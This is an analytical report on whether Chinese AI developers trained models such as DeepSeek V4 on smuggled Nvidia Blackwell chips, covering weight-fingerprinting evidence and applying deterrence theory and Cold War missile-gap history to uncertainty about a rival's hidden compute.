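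DeepSeek's use of H800s to train V3 doesn't point to smuggling, since Chinese companies had bought those chips legally before the 2023 ban. DeepSeek's chief executive has said that the company's problem was chip bans rather than money. The published chip-hours for V3 leave out experiments, so they don't show how many chips DeepSeek owned.

In December 2025 The Information reported that DeepSeek was building a new model with thousands of banned chips that smugglers had taken apart abroad and brought into China, according to China Money Network's *China’s AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026). PhoneArena's *Is China's DeepSeek using smuggled GPUs to train its next-gen AI model?* (2025) puts the number at 2,000 to 2,300 Blackwells and adds that data centres set up for show in Southeast Asia had ordered them. Nvidia said it had seen no evidence of such a scheme and called it far-fetched.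 PhoneArena reports that DeepSeek denied using Blackwells and said it was training on H800s and Ascend 910Cs, but China Money Network reports that DeepSeek didn't respond.

On 23 February 2026 a senior Trump administration official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its upcoming model on Nvidia Blackwell chips, probably at its data centre in Inner Mongolia. The official wouldn't say how the government knew or how DeepSeek had obtained the chips, according to The Straits Times' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*. DeepSeek didn't comment. A spokeswoman for China's foreign ministry said she wasn't aware of the circumstances, according to The Telegraph India's article of the same title.

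The larger version of DeepSeek's V4, released in April, uses 49 billion parameters per token and was trained on 33 trillion tokens. That training takes about 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations, three times as many as V3. At 35% utilisation, 2,000 to 2,300 B200s would finish it in 56 to 65 days, so the reported number of smuggled chips was enough to train the model. This makes the smuggling story more believable but doesn't confirm it, because the same chips in Malaysia could also have done the training.

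### Traces in the published models

Unemployment Labs, led by former OpenAI researcher Will DePue, produced the first technical evidence in November 2026. Before training starts, a developer fills the model with random numbers. The chip divides this task among its processor cores, so the order of the numbers depends partly on how many cores it has. Training changes the numbers but leaves a faint trace of where they started. DePue tried about 6 trillion combinations of starting values and core layouts to see which reproduced the trace.

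Six models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group, including both V4 models and Moonshot's Kimi K3, matched Blackwell chips. Older models from the same companies matched the Hopper generation. With so many combinations, chance alone should produce a best match about 8 standard deviations above the average, but the six models' matches were between 49 and 1,385 standard deviations above it. The method also correctly identified the hardware for all 24 models whose developers had named it.

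This is strong evidence that the developers created the starting values on Blackwells. It also supports the claim that they trained on Blackwells, because a developer would normally use the same machines for both, but it doesn't prove that or show where the chips were. The American official had predicted that DeepSeek would remove signs of its American chips from the model, but this one remained.

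At least one of the developers may have used its Blackwells outside China. In July 2026 the White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios said Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell chip, and used them in Thailand, probably for training. The Chinese embassy in Washington called his comments "entirely unfounded", according to AsiaOne's *US accuses China's Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic's Fable*. Renting such chips abroad was generally legal at the time, so the fingerprints are stronger evidence that developers had access to the chips than that the chips were smuggled.

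Other developers' newest models show no trace of Blackwell chips, and those from Alibaba, Tencent, Zhipu, Xiaomi and StepFun matched Hopper chips. The method can't distinguish the H800, which China could once buy legally, from the H100, which it couldn't.

The runs were small compared with the stock that smugglers may have brought in. The six models come from five training runs, because Moonshot's K3.1-Pro shares its starting values with K3. Unemployment Labs estimates that each run needed roughly 500 to 3,000 Blackwells for two to three months. Barik's *Did China use export-banned Nvidia chips* gives a combined figure of about 12,000 (range 7,000 to 22,000). This figure is higher than the sum of those estimates and may come from a revision. The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* notes that the researchers have little confidence in the chip counts. Even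 22,000 Blackwells are equivalent to only 55,000 H100e, a twelfth of Epoch AI's median for smuggled compute.

V4's main training took only 0.5% of the operations that 660,000 H100e could perform in 100 days. Smuggled chips may be serving users, running experiments or sitting in small clusters, or there may be fewer of them than Epoch AI estimates. There is no sign in the published models that anyone in China has combined hundreds of thousands of these chips.

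A model's quality is a poor guide to the compute used to train it. By DeepSeek's own tests, V4 is about three to six months behind the best American models in reasoning, although its main training took about a fiftieth of the operations Epoch AI attributes to Grok 4. Better methods explain part of this, and American companies say that copying explains another part. Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fake accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models for training. An observer who assumed that a strong Chinese model required a huge cluster would therefore overestimate the hidden stock. The fingerprint method could not detect a model that the state trained in secret, because it works only on models whose parameters are public.

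## How uncertainty about a rival's stock affects decisions: theory and history

A hidden stock of chips can influence a rival's decisions long before the chips are used. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e into China by the end of 2025. American officials don't know which end of that range is closer to the truth, but they still have to decide how strict to make export controls, how hard to push their own developers and, in an extreme case, whether to use sabotage or force. Political scientists have long studied the same problem with armies and nuclear programmes.

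### Why a rival's word settles little

War destroys things that both sides value, so two rational governments should be able to find a settlement that each prefers to fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why they sometimes fail to. In his example, two states have to divide $100, and a war would cost each of them $20. If each expects a 50% chance of winning, war is worth $30 to each (half of $100, minus $20), so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30. If each is sure it would win, war is worth $80 to each, and no division of $100 can give both that much.

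The same arithmetic shows how much disagreement the two can afford. If one state puts its chance of winning at p and the other puts its own chance at r, war is worth 100p − 20 to the first and 100r − 20 to the second. A settlement exists as long as these add up to no more than 100:

p + r ≤ 1.4

If two states agree about their relative strength, their estimates of their own chances of winning a war, p and r, add up to 1. Because of the costs of war, they can disagree somewhat and still both prefer a settlement. A hidden reserve makes a settlement harder to reach by widening the disagreement, since its owner rates its own chances more highly than the rival does.

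Both sides could avoid the war by comparing what they know, but Fearon argues that they often don't because each also wants a better deal. A state may exaggerate its strength to win concessions, or hide it because disclosure would make it vulnerable or spoil a surprise attack. A rival therefore learns nothing from a bare statement, since a state would say whatever got it the best terms. In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. German leaders gave the warning little weight, and their secretary of state had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Steps that a bluffing state would be reluctant to take, such as mobilising troops, are more convincing, but they can bring war closer.

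China has reasons both to overstate and to understate its supply of AI chips. If Beijing exaggerated its domestic production, it might persuade Washington that export controls are pointless. If it admitted to holding smuggled chips, it would invite more prosecutions and tighter rules. American officials would therefore have reason to doubt even an accurate official Chinese total.

### When acting on a suspicion pays

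Suppose that acting against a suspected reserve costs a government 30, in whatever units it uses, and that a large reserve left unanswered would cost it 100. If the probability of a large reserve is p, waiting costs 100p on average, while acting costs 30 whether the reserve exists or not. Acting pays when:

100p > 30, or p > 30%

A government can therefore think a large reserve unlikely and still do better to act.

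This makes the upper tail of an estimate more important than its median. Suppose, for illustration, that a reserve becomes dangerous above 1 million H100e. Epoch AI's median for smuggled compute is 660,000 H100e. If its estimate follows a lognormal distribution, the chance that the true figure exceeds 1 million is about 21%, which is too low to justify acting. An analyst with the same median but a 90% interval from 120,000 to 3.7 million would put the chance at about 34%, which is enough to justify it.

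Warnings from intelligence agencies change the probability, but by how much depends on false alarms. Start with a 20% chance of a large reserve, and suppose that a warning would follow in 80% of the cases where one exists and 30% of the cases where none does:

1. A true warning has a probability of 0.2 × 0.8 = 16%.
2. A false warning has a probability of 0.8 × 0.3 = 24%.
3. After a warning, the chance of a large reserve is 16 ÷ (16 + 24) = 40%.

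The government should act on the warning, even though it will be wrong six times out of ten. If false alarms occurred in 50% of harmless cases instead, the chance that the threat was real after a warning would be only 29%, and the government should wait.

Retaliation by the rival further raises the probability needed to justify acting. If China answers an American measure by cutting off supplies that American companies need, and this adds 15 to the cost of acting, the total cost is 45. Acting is then worthwhile only above 45%, so the 40% warning is no longer enough. If the measure also prevents only half the harm, because the rival has already put many of its chips to use, the threshold rises to 90% (45 ÷ 50). The threshold is much lower for low-cost measures. A measure that cost 3, prevented all the harm and provoked no reply would be worthwhile above 3%. If it prevented only a fifth of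 the harm, the threshold would still be only 15%. Uncertainty is therefore a better reason to add export inspectors than to impose a blockade.

All these calculations assume that leaders know how uncertain they are. Schub argues in *Are You Certain?* that leaders often overstate the precision of their information, and that this can make war more likely. He finds the error most common when the officials who run diplomacy don't contribute to the estimates and when leaders have no combat experience. With chips, overconfidence could also lead to complacency. An official who remembered only the 660,000 figure would overlook the one-in-five chance that the stock exceeds a million.

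### When the rival expects a response

In the example so far, the reserve either exists or doesn't. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, model a rival that decides whether to build one while considering how the other side will react. Their model has two players, a target that could arm in secret and a deterrer that could attack first. In its simpler version, they move as follows:

1. The target decides whether to pay for a build-up, which will strengthen it only in the next period.
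2. If the target is building, the deterrer finds out with some fixed probability. If it isn't, the deterrer never receives a false alarm.
3. The deterrer either attacks, which stops any build-up, or offers a settlement, which the target can accept or refuse.
4. In the next period, a target that has completed its build-up can demand better terms.

Peace holds in three situations. The build-up may gain the target less than it costs, so the target doesn't bother. The build-up may harm the deterrer less than a war would, so the deterrer puts up with it. Or detection may be so likely that the target doesn't dare:

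(1 − chance of detection) × gain from the build-up ≤ cost of the build-up

If none of these conditions holds, neither side can settle on one course. If the target always built, the deterrer would always attack, making building pointless. If the target never built, the deterrer would have no reason to attack, and building would become worthwhile. In equilibrium, both act unpredictably. The deterrer always attacks when it detects a build-up and sometimes attacks when it has detected nothing. The target builds just often enough that, when the deterrer finds no evidence, the chance of an undetected build-up equals the cost of war divided by the harm from the build-up. This is the same threshold as in the simple example, 30 ÷ 100, or 30%.

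The table uses Debs and Monteiro's formulas with the example's costs. It assumes that the target gains what the deterrer loses and that a build-up costs the target 40.

| Chance of detecting a build-up | Target builds | Deterrer attacks | Share of attacks that are mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% of the time | 60% of the time | 70% |
| 25% | 36% | 52% | 58% |
| 50% | 46% | 38% | 28% |
| 60% or more | never | never | none |

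Better detection makes attacks rarer and less often mistaken. But up to the 60% point it also makes build-ups more common, because a deterrer with good intelligence is more reassured when it sees no sign of one. A modest improvement in counting chips could therefore prevent some mistaken responses without discouraging anyone from hiding chips.

Debs and Monteiro developed the theory with the Iraq War of 2003 in mind. In *What Caused the Iraq War?* (2013), part of a debate on a political science blog, they argue that the attacks of 11 September 2001 made American leaders trust their intelligence less and fear an Iraqi nuclear weapon more. The United States expected fairly low losses in a war against Iraq, so it attacked without proof of a weapons programme, and it found no such programme. They cite the "one percent doctrine" attributed to Vice President Dick Cheney, under which the government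 should treat a very unlikely catastrophe as if it were certain. By the arithmetic above, acting on a 1% chance makes sense only if the catastrophe would do at least 100 times as much harm as acting. The United States didn't attack North Korea, which had a nuclear programme, because North Korea could have inflicted heavy losses with conventional weapons.

In the same debate, the political scientist David Lake doubts that uncertainty caused the Iraq War. He says nearly everyone in the Bush administration was convinced Iraq was developing banned weapons, and that the administration badly underestimated the cost of governing Iraq afterwards. He also thinks Saddam Hussein kept his intentions vague to deter Iran and opponents at home. Debs and Monteiro reply that officials weren't sure Iraq was arming but could not rule it out. Spaniel argues that imperfect information can't explain the war because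 Saddam took credible steps to reopen negotiations just before the fighting. If Lake is right, a better count of a rival's chips would do little to restrain a government that has already made up its mind.

### Why inspections may not help

States often refuse inspections that could resolve this uncertainty. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains that inspections risk giving a rival the information it needs for a successful attack. An inspector who checks that a base holds no banned weapons also learns where its defences are weak.

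Their model also has a state that might arm and a rival that might respond, but the first state can choose to allow monitoring. The response could be war, sanctions, limited strikes, covert action or a matching arms build-up, so the logic also covers measures such as export controls. For a deal to work, monitoring must be good enough to deter cheating, which sets a minimum level of openness, but must not reveal so much that the rival would rather exploit the information than keep the deal, which sets a maximum. If the minimum is above the maximum, no deal is possible. In the table above, the target stops building once the chance of detection reaches 60%. If it felt safe only with inspections that detected at most 50% of build-ups, the two sides could not agree.

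In Coe and Vaynman's model, if inspections revealed nothing of military use, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat, because the two sides could make inspections thorough enough to deter it. They therefore blame the failure of arms control on what inspections expose, rather than on mistrust alone. Between the world wars, the great powers managed to limit large warships, which each could count by spying, but not armies or air forces, which would have required inspections. Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections in the 1990s because it believed, with some reason, that the United States would use them to help overthrow the regime.

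AI chips have nearly every trait that Coe and Vaynman say makes inspections harder. They are small, they can be spread over many sites, and the civilian and military versions are the same. Inspectors would need extensive access to be confident of a count. That access would show the United States where China's data centres are, which it could use to plan cyberattacks or sabotage. It might also reveal which dealers supplied the chips, a particular worry for China because American officials could use the names to stop further shipments.

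*Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) argues that tools such as small satellites and AI can make an agreement harder to reach if they improve espionage along with monitoring. A meter that measures only a data centre's power use should be easier for China to accept than an inspector with access to the servers, though it also reveals less.

### The missile gap

From 1957 to 1961, many American officials believed that the Soviet Union was getting far ahead in intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which could reach the United States in about half an hour. Soviet missile tests and space flights in 1957 had alarmed them. In December 1957, American intelligence agencies concluded in *SNIE 11-10-57* that Moscow gave these missiles extremely high priority and might already have a crash programme. The agencies lacked firm numbers, so they defined 10 missiles ready for launch as a first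 capability and 500 as a substantial one, and admitted that both figures were arbitrary.

By 1960 the agencies disagreed widely about how many ICBMs the Soviet Union would soon have on launchers, according to the *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961).

| Forecast made in 1960 | Mid-1961 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| Army and Navy | 50 | 200 |
| CIA | 150 | 400 |
| Air Force | 200 | 700 |

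American estimates of the Soviet missile force were all far too high. In January 1961 Robert McNamara, the new defence secretary, and his deputy Roswell Gilpatric, who firmly believed in the missile gap, examined photographs from the Corona spy satellites. The launchers of the first Soviet ICBM were large and should have been easy to spot, but none appeared, according to the Military Wiki. The official estimate of June 1961 remained cautious, and the agencies waited until September to cut their figure from between 140 and 200 missiles to between 10 and 25, as the history site Weapons and Warfare recounts. Even the new figure was too high, as a later estimate in the State Department's historical records puts the deployment of the first-generation missile at four launchers at a single complex.

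Even the lowest of the agencies' forecasts for mid-1961 was more than 12 times too high. The true number of smuggled chips could also lie outside the range of competing estimates, because those estimates share many sources and assumptions.

An internal CIA history (1975) credits secret agents and intercepted communications, as well as satellites, with correcting the error. In the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (1961), analysts wrote that they were on "firmer ground than any previous estimate", although significant gaps remained.

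The agencies had erred mainly by assuming that the Soviet Union would build all the missiles it could. According to the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate* from the same period, Moscow had probably decided to deploy only a few of its cumbersome first missiles while it developed a smaller one. The CIA's *What was the Missile Gap?* adds that the supposed gap was between planned American missiles and expected Soviet ones. Estimates of chip smuggling risk the same error when they are based on China's demand or a fixed share of American production, because China may be able to smuggle in far more chips than it does.

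The error affected American politics and budgets more than the military balance. In November 1959 the Air Force's intelligence chief, Major General James Walsh, predicted that the Soviets would have 640 missiles on launchers by mid-1963. Weapons and Warfare describes such forecasts as a way to force up the Pentagon's budget, and says the scare did free up money for missiles. President Eisenhower had evidence from U-2 spy planes against the gap but kept it secret, so his reassurances convinced few people. The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968) accepts that the agency's estimates contributed to the crisis but denies that they caused it. The cost of the mistake is hard to estimate because the United States would have built many missiles anyway.

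It is also hard to tell whether the American reaction provoked the Soviet Union to build more missiles. By mid-1964 American analysts expected the Soviet Union to have 205 to 235 launchers. But it had been developing most of those missiles before the gap disappeared from American estimates, so the increase is weak evidence that it was responding to the United States. The supposed missile gap never led to a war. Its main result was extra weapons, which are also the most likely result of exaggerated fears about chips.

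### An underestimate and its consequences

Governments also fail to detect weapons programmes that exist. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq concealed from the United States how large and advanced its nuclear programme was. Coe and Vaynman report that Iraq had come very close to acquiring a nuclear weapon. For years after the war, it also hid parts of that programme and most of its biological weapons programme. The outside world discovered them only because Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected after a family quarrel.

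This underestimate contributed to the opposite error a decade later. Because Iraq had hidden its work so well before, American analysts didn't see a lack of evidence as a sign that the programmes had ended. Their conclusions in 1997, 1999 and 2002 that Iraq was still pursuing banned weapons rested almost entirely on the presumption that it was still hiding its work. But Iraq had suspended the programmes by 1996. Similarly, as more chip smuggling cases come to light, American officials could become less reassured by a lack of new evidence, even if smuggling has fallen.

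### How chips differ from missiles

Chips have to run for weeks or months before they produce a new model, so a rival has time to react if it notices, whereas a missile threatens its target as soon as it is ready to launch. A stock of chips that doesn't grow also soon becomes a small part of a country's compute, while a missile stays dangerous for many years.

The Corona photographs were so informative because the first Soviet ICBM needed a large launcher that had no other use. Stored chips need no such visible equipment, and even a data centre in plain view reveals little about its owner's intentions, because the same chips can recommend videos or train a military model. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) describe the resulting dilemma for arms control, in which states may want to limit a technology's military use without losing its civilian benefits. A treaty capping AI chips,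 for example, would restrict hospitals and shops as well as armies.

Other differences favour the observer. The Soviet Union built its own missiles, but smuggled Nvidia chips come from an American company with sales records, so Washington can investigate the supply and sometimes cut it off. It can also forbid chip rentals in third countries. Mistakenly tightened export rules are easier to reverse than a mistaken war, although lost customers may not come back. A false alarm about chips therefore usually does less harm than one in Debs and Monteiro's models, at least as long as governments respond with trade rules rather than force.

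### How much hidden chips matter

CNAS called countering AI chip smuggling a national security priority in the title of its 2025 study. The argument is that smuggled chips undermine the purpose of export controls by reaching buyers the United States specifically wanted to exclude. They also make up about a third of the compute inside China, according to Epoch AI's median estimate.

Erich Grunewald also considers the problem serious but doesn't think it defeats the controls. He forecast that smuggling and illegal orders abroad would supply only about 15% of China's new compute in 2026. Without the controls, Chinese companies could buy Blackwell chips openly, at normal prices and with Nvidia's support.

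Epoch AI's figures put the American stock at about 14 million H100e at the end of 2025, so 660,000 H100e would be less than 5% of it. At its estimated 2026 rate, Nvidia makes 660,000 H100e in about 11 days. Even the highest figure that Tom's Hardware derived from SemiAnalysis's estimate, 3.75 million H100e, would be about a quarter of the American stock.

These positions conflict less than they seem to, because they compare smuggled chips with different things. Smuggling probably can't give China more compute than the United States, but it can determine whether a few Chinese developers can train models near the frontier. Even at the top of Epoch AI's range, the smuggled stock is small for an official who worries about the overall balance. But a cluster of 100,000 chips may be enough to train a single dangerous model, so the national total matters much less to an official who worries about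 that.

### Applying the theories to an AI race

The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's theory to a race for artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It argues that private information creates a significant risk of a pre-emptive attack, but that commitment problems create a larger one, because a state close to winning the race would have trouble convincing others that it won't exploit its victory. If so, a perfect count of chips would remove only part of the danger, and could even increase it if the losing side learned how far behind it was.

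War on the Rocks applies Coe and Vaynman's work to the verification of AI agreements but warns against taking the comparison with nuclear weapons too far. Some nuclear agreements worked partly because both sides accepted that they were equally vulnerable. An AI race that might give the winner a lasting monopoly may not offer that basis for restraint.

Both arguments depend on the idea that a lead in AI could be decisive, and many who hold it also believe a state must act within a limited window, before its rival catches up. There are good reasons to doubt that compute alone creates or ends such a window. Fearon argues that a rival's growing power doesn't by itself explain a preventive war, because the two states could still strike a bargain that reflected the change, unless the rising state couldn't commit to it. CSIS also points out that a country's total compute is a poor guide to how much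 one developer can use.

DeepSeek's V4 is a further reason for doubt. By the company's own tests, it is only a few months behind the best American models in reasoning, despite a far smaller training run than Grok 4's. Epoch AI's median estimate of the hidden stock equals about six months of growth in compute, so a government that timed its decisions by chip counts alone could be wrong by as much as the whole lead it was trying to protect.
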